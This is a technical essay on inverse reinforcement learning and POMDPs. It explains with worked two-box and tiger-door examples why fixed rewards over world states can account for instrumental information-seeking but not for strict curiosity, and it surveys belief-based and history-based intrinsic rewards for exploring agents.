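# Why rewards over world states struggle to represent curiosity and information-seeking

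## Rewards, beliefs and the inference of motives from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. These methods look for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, such that an agent maximising its total reward would behave roughly as the record shows. Economists, roboticists and psychologists all use versions of this idea, and most versions assign rewards to states of the world, such as being at home or sitting in traffic. But people and animals also act to find things out, and it is much less clear that rewards over world states can represent that.

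Suppose a woman who wants to thread a needle in the evening first walks across the room to stand beside a lamp. An observer could infer that she likes being near lamps, that she needs light to see the needle, or that she is curious about the lamp, which is new and has an odd switch. All three explanations predict the same walk, and their predictions differ only when circumstances change. At noon, beside a bright window, she would stay in her chair if she only needed light, but would still go to the lamp if she liked being near lamps. If she were curious about the switch, she would go once or twice and lose interest after learning how it works.

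The cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio called acts like the walk towards the light epistemic actions. Their main example, as *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* recounts, was Tetris players' habit of turning a falling block on the screen, instead of in their heads, to find out where it fits. The player turns the block for information rather than for its new position, and the woman may not want to stand by a lamp for its own sake either.

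### Seeing all of the world, or part of it

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it by a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). A world state fully describes the environment at a given moment, but not what the agent knows about it. The agent tries to maximise its expected total discounted reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, an agent with an infinite horizon always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

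An agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. An MDP model of a woman threading a needle therefore assumes she already knows exactly where the eye is. An observer using this model can still explain why she walks to a lamp, by setting the transition function so that threading succeeds more often beside one. But this treats the light as a tool that makes threading easier, like a better pair of pliers, and leaves out the information it gives her.

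The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, puts it back. The agent receives an observation in place of the state, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. To keep track of where it stands, the agent holds a belief b, a probability distribution over world states given what it has seen and done. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule supplies the new belief:

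b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O reweights these probabilities by how well each state fits the observation, and the division makes them add up to one.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The agent initially gives each door a probability of 0.5, then hears a growl on the left. The left door now has weight 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right door 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing the left door's weight by the sum of the two gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. A second growl from the same side raises this belief to about 0.97, although the state of the world has not changed.

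A belief summarises everything in the agent's past that bears on the present state, so the agent can plan over beliefs as if they were states. This formulation is called a belief MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both. For example, a robot loses time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns something when it crashes into a dead end. An observer trying to infer the agent's motives therefore cannot rely on the model to label which actions are searches.

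### What a reward may depend on

A state-based reward depends only on the world state and, in some forms, on the action taken and the state that follows. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the common forms as R(s), R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′). In a POMDP the agent does not know s, so it averages R over its belief. If opening the safe door gives a reward of 10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100, then opening a door at even odds has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. The reward is still state-based, because the belief only supplies the weights of the average. The agent gets no reward for being certain or for merely believing that things are good.

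A belief-based reward depends on the belief itself, for example on how uncertain it is. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives an example from active inference, a theory of behaviour that grew out of neuroscience. Wei rewrites the active inference objective as a belief MDP whose reward is the sum of an ordinary state-based reward, averaged as above, and the information gain, which is the expected size of the shift from the belief before an observation to the belief after it. Suppose a listener at the tiger's doors receives one unit of reward per bit of information. The first listen, from even odds, gives a reward of 0.39, and the second, from a belief of 0.85, gives about 0.21, even though the tiger and the action are the same both times. Wei also shows that the averaged state-based reward is linear in the belief, while the version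 with information gain is concave, and warns that the added term can distract an agent from its task.

A history-based reward depends on past states or observations, such as how often the agent has visited a place. Many of the rewards that engineers give to exploring machines are of this sort. They are intrinsic, meaning that the agent generates them itself rather than receiving them from a task. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) lists bonuses for novel states and for progress in prediction, among others. It also describes a humanoid robot that chose which skills to practise by how fast it was improving at them. The robot began by moving its own hand, which led it by accident to a joystick, then to a toy crane that the joystick controlled, and then to a ball that the crane could push. If the robot had been rewarded only for moving the ball, random movements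 would have taken a very long time to produce any reward.

A reward is stationary if the same input always earns the same amount, so whether a reward is stationary depends on what counts as the input. The listener's bonus is stationary over beliefs, since a first listen from even odds is always worth 0.39. A reward on world states would have to change from one growl to the next to give the same bonus. Similarly, a bonus for rarely visited places is fixed as a function of the visit count but changes over time as a function of the place. The same evening can therefore be described as one in which the lamp became less rewarding, or as one in which learning stayed as rewarding as ever and she finished learning about the lamp.

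### From behaviour back to a reward

Russell, who named inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), defined the problem as finding the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) quotes this formulation and treats IRL as a mechanical version of how people attribute beliefs and desires to each other, with the reward standing for the desires. The version that became standard is narrower. Arora and Doshi define the input as an MDP without its reward, together with a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the output as the reward that best explains those trajectories. This definition leaves out the agent's sensory inputs because an agent in an MDP observes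 the full state.

To get from trajectories to a reward, the observer needs a theory of how rewards produce choices. Real people are inconsistent, and a theory on which they always take the best action breaks at the first odd choice. The most widely used alternative makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) ÷ σ) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′) ÷ σ)

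Here Q(s, a) is the value of an action, meaning the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent keeps choosing by the same rule. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when σ is 1 and 98% of the time when σ is 0.25. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret the steepness of the rule as how rational the observer takes the agent to be. Economists arrived at the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in the economists' version, the agent always takes the best action, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see all of its reasons.

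The rule has a justification in the principle of maximum entropy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many patterns of behaviour would match the demonstrator's average feature totals, and they pick the most random of these, on the ground that any other choice would add preferences for which the data give no evidence. Paths with equal reward then come out equally likely, and better paths exponentially more so. The observer's computation runs in a loop:

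1. Guess the feature weights.
2. Work backwards from the future to find the value of every action under those weights, and from the values the choice probabilities.
3. Work forwards to find how much of each feature an agent choosing this way would collect.
4. Compare that with what the demonstrator collected, raise the weights of features the model collects too little of, lower the others, and repeat until the totals match.

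Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They treated over 300,000 road segments as states and described them by features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Taxi drivers suit the method because they know the streets and do little on a trip to find anything out.

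Even ideal data are consistent with many rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. The exponential rule excludes that solution, since an agent with zero reward would choose at random, but many others remain. The ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between two values, so it cannot determine their level. One can even use the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. As Rawat and Rust note, this fits the observed choices perfectly, and it amounts to saying that people enjoy each act exactly as much as their habit of doing it suggests.

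The general form of the ambiguity is known as reward shaping. Pick any function h of the state, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)

Behaviour stays the same. Let h be 5 at the lamp and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. The woman receives a reward of 4.5 for walking up to the lamp and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. If she leaves at the next step, the penalty is discounted to 4.5 and the total is zero. If she lingers, she incurs a further penalty of 0.5 per step, and the total is still zero. An observer therefore cannot tell a woman who is indifferent to lamps from one who loves arriving at them and hates leaving them. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is essentially the only ambiguity when the environment and the discount factor are known, so behaviour determines the reward up to such a function of the state.

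This ambiguity would be harmless if the observer only wanted to predict what the same woman would do in the same room. But if the floor is polished so that half of her attempts to reach the lamp fail, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Each attempt still earns 4.5, but she faces the penalty for leaving only half the time, so trying to reach the lamp now brings a net gain that it didn't before. The observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching her in more than one setting. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

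Behaviour also depends on beliefs, which makes the reward harder to infer. Most researchers assume that the agent's expectations match the true probabilities, and then solve for the reward. A man may open an empty drawer because he wrongly expects to find scissors there, but under that assumption the only available explanation is that he likes looking into empty drawers. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players that does the reverse. It takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and infers what servers believe about the effect of their serves. Behaviour alone seldom reveals both the reward and the beliefs. The problem is even harder when the demonstrator sees only part of the world, because their beliefs change each time they look.

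### Information with a use and without one

Some information-seeking is instrumental, meaning that it serves to improve later choices. A surgeon, for example, orders a biopsy before deciding whether to operate on a tumour because the result may change the decision. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett and colleagues, 2016) uses this example for the instrumental view of information, on which an observation is worth what it adds to expected reward through those choices. This amount is called the value of information. Paying a clairvoyant $100 to predict which way the market will move is worthwhile only if acting on the prediction should bring in more than $100. Animals make similar trades. *To know or not to know?* describes foraging tasks in which they give up some immediate reward for information that increases their later rewards.

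Curiosity in the strict sense is non-instrumental information-seeking, which means gathering information that cannot improve any later choice. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* cites experiments in which people spent money, exerted physical effort or endured pain to learn a lottery's outcome immediately, even though knowing it could not affect their current or later winnings.

Definitions of non-instrumental information differ in substance. *Metacognition of curiosity* calls information non-instrumental if it does not lead directly to immediate, tangible benefits, a much weaker condition than being useless for every later choice. Oudeyer imagines a baby who cannot reach a box of sweets, goes back to playing with whatever is on the floor, and some months later can walk, push a chair across the room and climb it. The play brought no immediate benefit but later proved very useful.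 The baby was therefore curious by the weaker definition but not by the strict one, because what it learned on the floor could plainly have improved a later choice.

It is also hard for an observer to tell whether information is useful to someone. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, a study from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people sought answers as if maximising their expected usefulness, even in a setting where earlier researchers had attributed the behaviour to idle curiosity. The study defined usefulness relative to each person's own motivational state, so its measure may count almost any interest as useful. Still, an observer who can think of no reason for someone to look something up may be wrong to conclude that there was none. Usefulness can be ruled out most safely in cases like the lotteries, or when people want to know the outcomes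 of future events that nobody can change, a desire that Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*.

Suppose a woman wants to know what a switch does because she needs light to thread a needle. She is seeking information instrumentally, and an observer may need to specify only a reward for the threaded needle. If she wonders about the switch but will never have to use it, she is curious in the strict sense. Her behaviour then changes once she finds out, even though the room and the lamp are the same. Economists who model learning include the agent's current beliefs in the state, as Rawat and Rust observe, and a reward on that enlarged state is no longer a reward on the world alone. The question is whether one stationary reward over world states can represent the motive to find out, or whether the reward must depend on beliefs.

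## How information-seeking arises from a reward that never mentions information

A reward over world states can explain much of the looking, asking and testing that people do. An agent that plans over its beliefs gathers information whenever it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it, even though its reward function has no term for knowledge.

### Two boxes and a look

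Suppose a prize lies in one of two closed boxes. The player may open only one, and she initially thinks both are equally likely to hold it. Before opening a box, she may look through a clouded pane in the lid. Each look indicates the right box 80% of the time, independently of earlier looks. Her reward is state-based: 10 for opening the box with the prize, 0 for opening the other, and −1 for each look.

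If she guesses, she can expect 5. If she looks once and follows the answer, she can expect 8 − 1 = 7, so looking is better. A second look, however, gains her nothing by itself. If it agrees with the first, she opens the box she would have opened anyway. If it disagrees, she is back at even odds and might as well keep to her first choice. More patient plans do raise her accuracy, but the extra looks cost more than they bring in:

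| Plan | Chance of opening the right box | Average number of looks | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Look once | 80% | 1 | 7.00 |
| Look twice | 80% | 2 | 6.00 |
| Look twice, and again if the answers differ | 89.6% | 2.32 | 6.64 |
| Look until one box leads by two answers | 94.1% | 2.94 | 6.47 |

Once one box leads by two answers, even certainty would add less than 0.6 to her expected reward, and another look subtracts 1. The best plan is therefore to look exactly once.

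Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, give a formula for the net gain from one look at even odds:

(p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻) − c

Here p is the accuracy of the look, R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards for a right and a wrong choice, and c is the price of looking. For the boxes, the net gain is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, the difference between an expected reward of 7 with a look and 5 without. If the prize were worth only 3, the gain would be −0.1 and the player would guess without looking. At the tiger's doors, where the wrong choice has a reward of −100, one listen brings a net gain of 37.5. An observer who watched the player under many prizes and prices would see her look when the formula predicts, and would not need curiosity to explain it.

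### Why free information never hurts a planner

In the belief MDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, chance enters only through the observation, because Bayes' rule then fixes the new belief b′. The optimal value of a belief is

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

The reward R appears only in the first sum. Information matters through the second sum, because an action that produces more useful beliefs leads to higher values of V(b′). The agent will therefore accept a lower reward now to reach those beliefs.

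This is because V is convex, which means that it never bends downwards. A complete plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. Its expected reward is an average over world states, weighted by the belief, so with two states it forms a straight line when plotted against the belief. The optimal value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. Kaelbling and colleagues explain intuitively that an agent in the middle of the belief range earns less because it does not know which state it is in and so cannot fit its action to the state.

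A look moves the player's belief in the left box from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. For any observation, the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one. On a convex curve, the average height of two points is never below the height of the curve midway between them. Here, the best choice of box is worth 8 at either new belief and 5 at the old one. The difference of 3 is the value of the information, and the player gives up 1 to get it.

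The philosopher I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note of 1967. He was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to that evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the share of expected utility that comes from choosing act j when the answer turns out to be k. Someone who learns the answer first can choose the best act for each answer, while someone who does not must choose a single act for all of them. The proof compares the two totals:

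Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side cannot be smaller, because the informed person could always ignore the answer and do what the uninformed person does. For the boxes, f is 4 when the player opens the box the look indicates and 1 when she opens the other. Choosing after the look gives 4 + 4 = 8, and choosing without it gives 4 + 1 = 5. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the answer.

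In 1931, before Good's work, the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already written a proof, which appeared in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

The theorem assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. For example, if lifting the pane let the prize escape, the player would do better to guess. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, that in such exceptions learning has a hidden drawback, which must be weighed against its benefits. This reply saves the principle but makes an observer's task harder, because the observer can explain any refusal to look by supposing a drawback that nobody can see.

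### When the looking stops

A state-based reward leads to information-seeking only if the planner predicts how its own beliefs will change, plans far enough ahead to include the choice it makes after observing, and would choose differently depending on what it observes.

An open-loop planner updates its beliefs correctly whenever it sees something, but plans as if it never will. When it considers looking at the boxes, it predicts that its belief will still be 0.5 afterwards, because that is the average of the possible new beliefs. It therefore gives looking a value of 5 − 1 = 4 and guessing a value of 5, so it guesses. If someone forced it to look, it would follow the answer and win 80% of the time. It has the same reward and ability to learn as the sensible player, but it never chooses to look.

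Another popular shortcut, known as QMDP, makes the opposite mistake. It values each action as if the true state will become visible one step later. Suppose the player can also sit still without penalty. QMDP assigns a value of 10 to sitting still, because it assumes the player will soon see which box holds the prize, and only 9 to looking. The player therefore sits still, learns nothing, and repeats the same choice forever. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that when planners of this family skip an informative action whose information is worth more than the penalty for taking it, they lose at least the difference.

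Whether a player looks also depends on how far ahead she plans. A player with a single move left will not look, because she could never use the answer. A planner that considers only one more look at a time can stop too early when several looks together are worth more than each one separately. If the penalty for each look is lowered to 0.5, the second look still cannot improve the player's choice by itself, so this planner stops after the first, with an expected total reward of 7.5. A planner that considers longer sequences keeps looking until one box leads by two answers, which raises the expected total to 7.94. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that decision analysts usually accept this short-sightedness because evaluating every possible sequence of tests is intractable.

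Cooper and Velasquez compared short and long planning horizons in a version of the tiger problem where opening a door ends the game. After a first growl, hearing one from the other side would only return the agent to even odds. With the same reward function, a planner that looked one step ahead picked the right door 84.6% of the time and averaged a reward of −7.98, while one that looked six steps ahead was right 99.5% of the time and averaged +5.15.

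An answer is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever it turned out to be. Suppose a friend's tip has made the player 90% sure that the prize is in the left box. Even if a look then points to the right, her belief in the left box falls only to 69%, so she still opens it. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) recounts Radner and Stiglitz's 1984 observation that a small amount of information may be worth nothing even when a larger amount is worth a good deal. The paper shows that this depends on how amounts of information are measured, and that on one natural measure the first small piece has some value in any non-trivial decision.

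The agent in the tiger problem can also listen for reasons other than gaining information, so an observer shouldn't count every listen as information-seeking. With one step left, Kaelbling and colleagues' agent listens whenever it is less than 90% sure which door is safe. It cannot use what it hears, since it will never act again. It listens because that is the only way to avoid opening a door, and listening gives a reward of −1, while opening a door at even odds gives −45 on average.

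### Agents that learn to explore from reward alone

The agents described so far had a correct model of their world and used it to compute the best plan. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to explore from reward alone. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict the value of each action from its history of actions, observations and rewards, and had it take the action with the highest predicted value. The model received no bonus for novelty or information. In one task, it chose among three slot machines whose odds stayed fixed for a random number of rounds and then changed.

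The agent scored 0.70 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who knows the odds. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61. When the odds lasted one round on average, the agent's score fell to 0.04, as one would expect if learning about machines that are about to change is of little use. When Rentschler and Roberts cut the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32, the score fell to −0.05.

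When training ignored rewards from later rounds, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 in a grid world where the agent had to find a goal over many steps, but it hardly changed on the slot machines. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's predictions vary almost at random when it has little evidence, so the agent tries different machines without placing any value on what it will learn. If so, some of these agents' apparent information-seeking is closer to noise. They also measured exploration mainly by the reward earned, which cannot by itself separate better searching from better use of what the agent happened to find.

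### An information bonus in place of foresight

An agent with too little foresight may still seek information if its designer adds a reward for doing so. Active inference, in its original form, combines open-loop planning with such a reward, and Wei asks how far the reward makes up for the missing foresight.

Wei defines the value of information in a POMDP as an action's value under a planner that accounts for future changes in its beliefs, minus the same action's value under an open-loop planner. For looking at the boxes, these values are 7 and 4, so the value of information is again 3. Wei proves that this difference is never negative, which extends Good's result to long sequences of choices. Wei also proves that the advantage of accounting for belief changes at any step is small when the expected information gain is small.

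A suitable bonus for information can reproduce the right behaviour exactly. A first look at the boxes supplies 0.28 bits, and a second would supply 0.18. If the open-loop planner receives between about 3.6 and 5.5 units of reward per bit, it looks once and then opens a box, as the far-sighted player does. With a smaller bonus it guesses without looking, and with a larger one it looks again when it should stop. The right range depends on the prize, the penalty for looking and the accuracy of the look, so a bonus that works for these boxes may fail for others.

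Wei's main theorem puts upper bounds on how much reward each agent loses compared with the optimal one. For the open-loop planner, the bound includes an information term, the loss due to missing information, which grows with γRₘₐₓ ÷ (1 − γ)², where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. The bonus subtracts an amount that grows only with 1 ÷ (1 − γ). When γ is 0.9 and Rₘₐₓ is 10, it removes about 1% of the information term. These are worst-case bounds, so the true benefit may be much larger, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the agent with the bonus earns more in any particular task.

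Wei's theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It requires every step to supply at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. The two-box and two-door examples each have only one bit of uncertainty in total, so the theorem covers neither. It also assumes that the optimal agent's choices look no worse to the agent with the bonus than to the open-loop planner, which is close to part of what one would want to prove. The analysis makes it plausible that an information bonus can substitute for foresight, but it guarantees little about how well.

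A later version of active inference predicts its own belief changes and also keeps the bonus. Wei points out that the bonus then no longer approximates anything the planner lacks, but can still distract it. Cooper and Velasquez tested this combination with a fixed bonus of one unit per nat, and their results fit Wei's account. In the tiger task, where planning six steps ahead was enough, the bonus made almost no difference (+5.23 against +5.15). On a grid of 64 cells with a hidden target, where the planner could look only two steps ahead, it raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. But in a task of inspecting eight components for faults, the bonus led the agent to gather more information than the reward justified. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.0% to 87.9%, while the average reward fell from −17.85 to −20.60.

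## What a fixed reward over world states cannot express

Each look into the two boxes helped the player make a later choice. Suppose instead that she has already chosen the left box and cannot change her choice. The prize is still worth 10, a look still has a reward of −1, and she may look as often as she likes before someone opens the box. In the lottery experiments described earlier, people in a similar position paid to know the outcome early. A player who maximises a state-based reward would not look, whatever numbers the reward assigns to world states.

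### An answer that changes nothing

Before looking, she gives the left box a probability of 0.5 and expects a reward of 5. Looking moves her belief to either 0.8, where she expects 8, or 0.2, where she expects 2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so on average she still expects 5, and she has given up 1 to look.

The same holds for any number of states and any kind of observation. Fix what the agent will do from now on, and let v(s) be the total reward this plan brings on average if the true state is s. An agent with belief b then expects L(b) = Σₛ b(s) v(s). If it first makes an observation o, which changes its belief to bₒ, it expects on average

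Σₒ Pr(o) L(bₒ) = Σₛ [Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ(s)] v(s) = Σₛ b(s) v(s) = L(b)

The term in square brackets is the average of the possible new beliefs, which equals the old belief. So if looking doesn't change the world, the observation adds nothing to the expected reward. In the original game, the player gained from looking because she could then switch to a better plan, which moved her from one straight line to a higher one. Once she has handed in her choice, she has only one line and can no longer switch.

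The exponential rule can explain an occasional payment of this kind as an error, but it cannot explain why someone usually pays. Under the rule, an agent sometimes takes the worse of two actions, but always less than half the time, however large σ is.

The observer could also attach a reward to the act of looking. A reward of 2 per look would make the player pay, and the observer could withhold the reward when someone has painted over the pane. But the expected reward for looking is Σₛ b(s) R(s, look), which is again a straight line in the belief. At even odds, it lies halfway between its value for a player certain of the left box and its value for a player certain of the right. So if a look is worth 2 at even odds, it must be worth at least 2 in at least one of the two cases where the player is already certain. A curious person would give it no value in either case, but a straight line that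 is zero at both ends can't be positive in the middle.

A reward for learning therefore needs a score that is a nonlinear function of the agent's belief. The sum of the squared probabilities, for example, is 0.5 at even odds and 0.68 after a look, whichever box the look favours. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that any continuous, strictly convex score works if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each of them a nonzero probability. An agent rewarded for the total rise in such a score always gets more reward from a way of acting that yields strictly more evidence.

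The linearity argument applies to real people only after an experimenter has ruled out hidden uses of the answer, such as planning the evening around a lottery result.

### Interest that fades while the world stays the same

Suppose one of the boxes now holds a worthless button instead of the prize. The player has no choice to make and nothing to win, but she is curious where the button is. She gets a reward of 10 for each nat of uncertainty she loses (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and each look still subtracts 1 from her reward. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p ln p. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) explains entropy as the average information needed to determine an unknown value.

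| Looks so far | Belief in the favoured box | Uncertainty left (nats) | Expected loss of uncertainty from another look (nats) | Reward for that look, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither box leads | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 | +0.93 |
| One box leads by one | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.126 | +0.26 |
| One box leads by two | 0.94 | 0.224 | 0.045 | −0.55 |

If she considers one look at a time, she keeps looking until one box leads by two, then stops. This takes two looks in 68% of games and 2.94 on average. Only her belief changes, while the button and the boxes stay where they were.

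A fixed reward for looking cannot reproduce this. If the reward is 1.5, every look brings a net gain of 0.5 and she never stops, while at 0.9 she never starts. Making the reward depend on where the button is does not help either. The beliefs at which she should stop, 0.94 and 0.06 for the left box, average to 0.5, so the expected reward at even odds is the average of the expected rewards at those two beliefs. If looking brings a net gain at even odds, it must also bring one at one or other of the stopping points, and she would keep looking there.

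Adding noise or a clock brings behavior under a fixed reward closer to the curious player's, but the data still show a difference. Under the exponential rule with a fixed reward for looking, the chance of stopping is the same after every look. An observer could tune the reward to give 2.94 looks on average, but then 34% of players would stop after a single look, which the curious player never does. If the state includes the number of steps taken, the reward can fall to zero after the second look. The player would then stop even if her two looks had disagreed and left her at even odds, while the curious player would keep looking.

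Designers of exploring machines usually let the reward fade with experience. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives two formulas for such a bonus, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. With the second, the woman's first three visits to the lamp would earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. If walking over carries a penalty of 0.6, she goes twice and then stays in her chair. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a falling bonus means the agent's target keeps changing while it learns. These bonuses also fall with each visit regardless of what the agent has learned. At the boxes, a count bonus would lead to the same number of looks whether or not the answers agreed.

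Visiting one place can also make its neighbours less informative. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone surveying gorilla nests, where a flight over one area reduces what the drone can learn from the next. Suppose that ten nests are visible from the air at each of two clearings, but eight of these are visible from both. Visiting either clearing is worth 10 and visiting both is worth 12. No pair of fixed rewards, one per clearing, gives these totals, because each clearing must be worth 10 on its own, which makes the two together worth 20. Rewards like the drone's are called submodular, which means that a new place adds at least as much to a small set of visited places as to any larger set that includes all of those places. The paper proves that planning for such rewards is hard even to approximate in the worst case, although its method,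 which rewards each step for what it adds to the places already seen, did well in simulations.

### Two identical rooms

Curious people also tend to spread their attention. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives the example of an agent that starts midway between two rooms and has just enough steps to tour both and come back. Let r be the total reward for touring the left room and q the total for the right. Two tours of the left room bring 2r, two of the right bring 2q, and one of each brings r + q, which is halfway between. Touring both rooms is therefore never better than touring the more rewarding one twice, and only ties with it when r = q, so no fixed reward makes seeing both rooms the single best plan.

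*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalises this. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that an agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted if needed. The agent's expected reward is then Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), which is linear in these shares, just as it was linear in the belief. Evenness is not linear in them. Measured by entropy, it is 0 for an agent that spends all its time in one room and 0.693 for an agent that divides its time equally between two rooms. The paper defines a convex MDP as any problem in which the agent minimises a convex function of its time shares. One example is maximum-entropy exploration, in which the agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible.

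They prove that in some environments no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as a goal of this kind. For every fixed reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. But when the goal is to spread visits evenly, every deterministic policy can fall short. A fixed reward can still make the agent that spreads its visits evenly optimal, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. However, an observer who inferred that reward would learn nothing about the agent's motive.

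The difficulty extends beyond exploration. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates a theorem that every finite environment of this type has a set of acceptable policies that no standard reward can express. For example, suppose a guard must turn the same way at two junctions. If his turn at one junction doesn't affect his route to the other, any reward that makes both the left-only and right-only patrols optimal also makes it optimal to turn left at one and right at the other.

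A sequence of changing rewards can do what a fixed one cannot. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, repeat the following steps:

1. Estimate how often the agent visits each state under its current mixture of policies.
2. Set a new reward that is higher for the states it visits less.
3. Find a policy that is close to the best for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture and start again.

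If the first policy stays in the left room, the next reward favours the right room and the next policy goes there. Each policy is a good response to a fixed reward but neglects one room, while the mixture of policies covers both. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture can get arbitrarily close to the most even spread and that, for smooth enough goals, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Zahavy and colleagues describe the same procedure as a game in which one player sets rewards and the other responds. Their title can say that reward is "enough" because the reward may change from round to round.

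However, the mixture is even only on average across runs. The agent draws one policy at the start of each run and keeps it to the end, so it may see only one room per run. Mutti and colleagues therefore aim for an even spread within each run. An agent that considers only its current position can do no better than choose at random whenever it stands between the rooms, so it misses one of them in half of its runs, while an agent that remembers where it has been always sees both. Mutti and colleagues prove that wherever the best memoryless policy has to randomise, it does worse than the best policy with memory. In a test with three states in a row and nine steps, the agent with memory took an ideal path in all 100 runs, while the memoryless agent often did not.

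An agent can cover states evenly without learning how its environment works. Viteri and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action would reveal an unknown fact about the environment's workings. An agent that maximises the entropy of its state visits never takes that action. Instead, it goes to a randomly chosen state that reveals nothing and stays there.

They found similar failures with other history-based rewards in a second example, a machine whose alarm will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either keep a display of random digits and colours running, or leave the display off and inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours the display whenever the agent is scored over 64 steps or more, and rewards for surprising observations favour it at every discount factor. The agent already knows the odds of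 every digit and colour, so it learns nothing from watching the display. A reward that depends on history can fade and spread in ways that a fixed reward over world states cannot, but it may still favour noise over evidence.

### Learning a reward, with and without a memory

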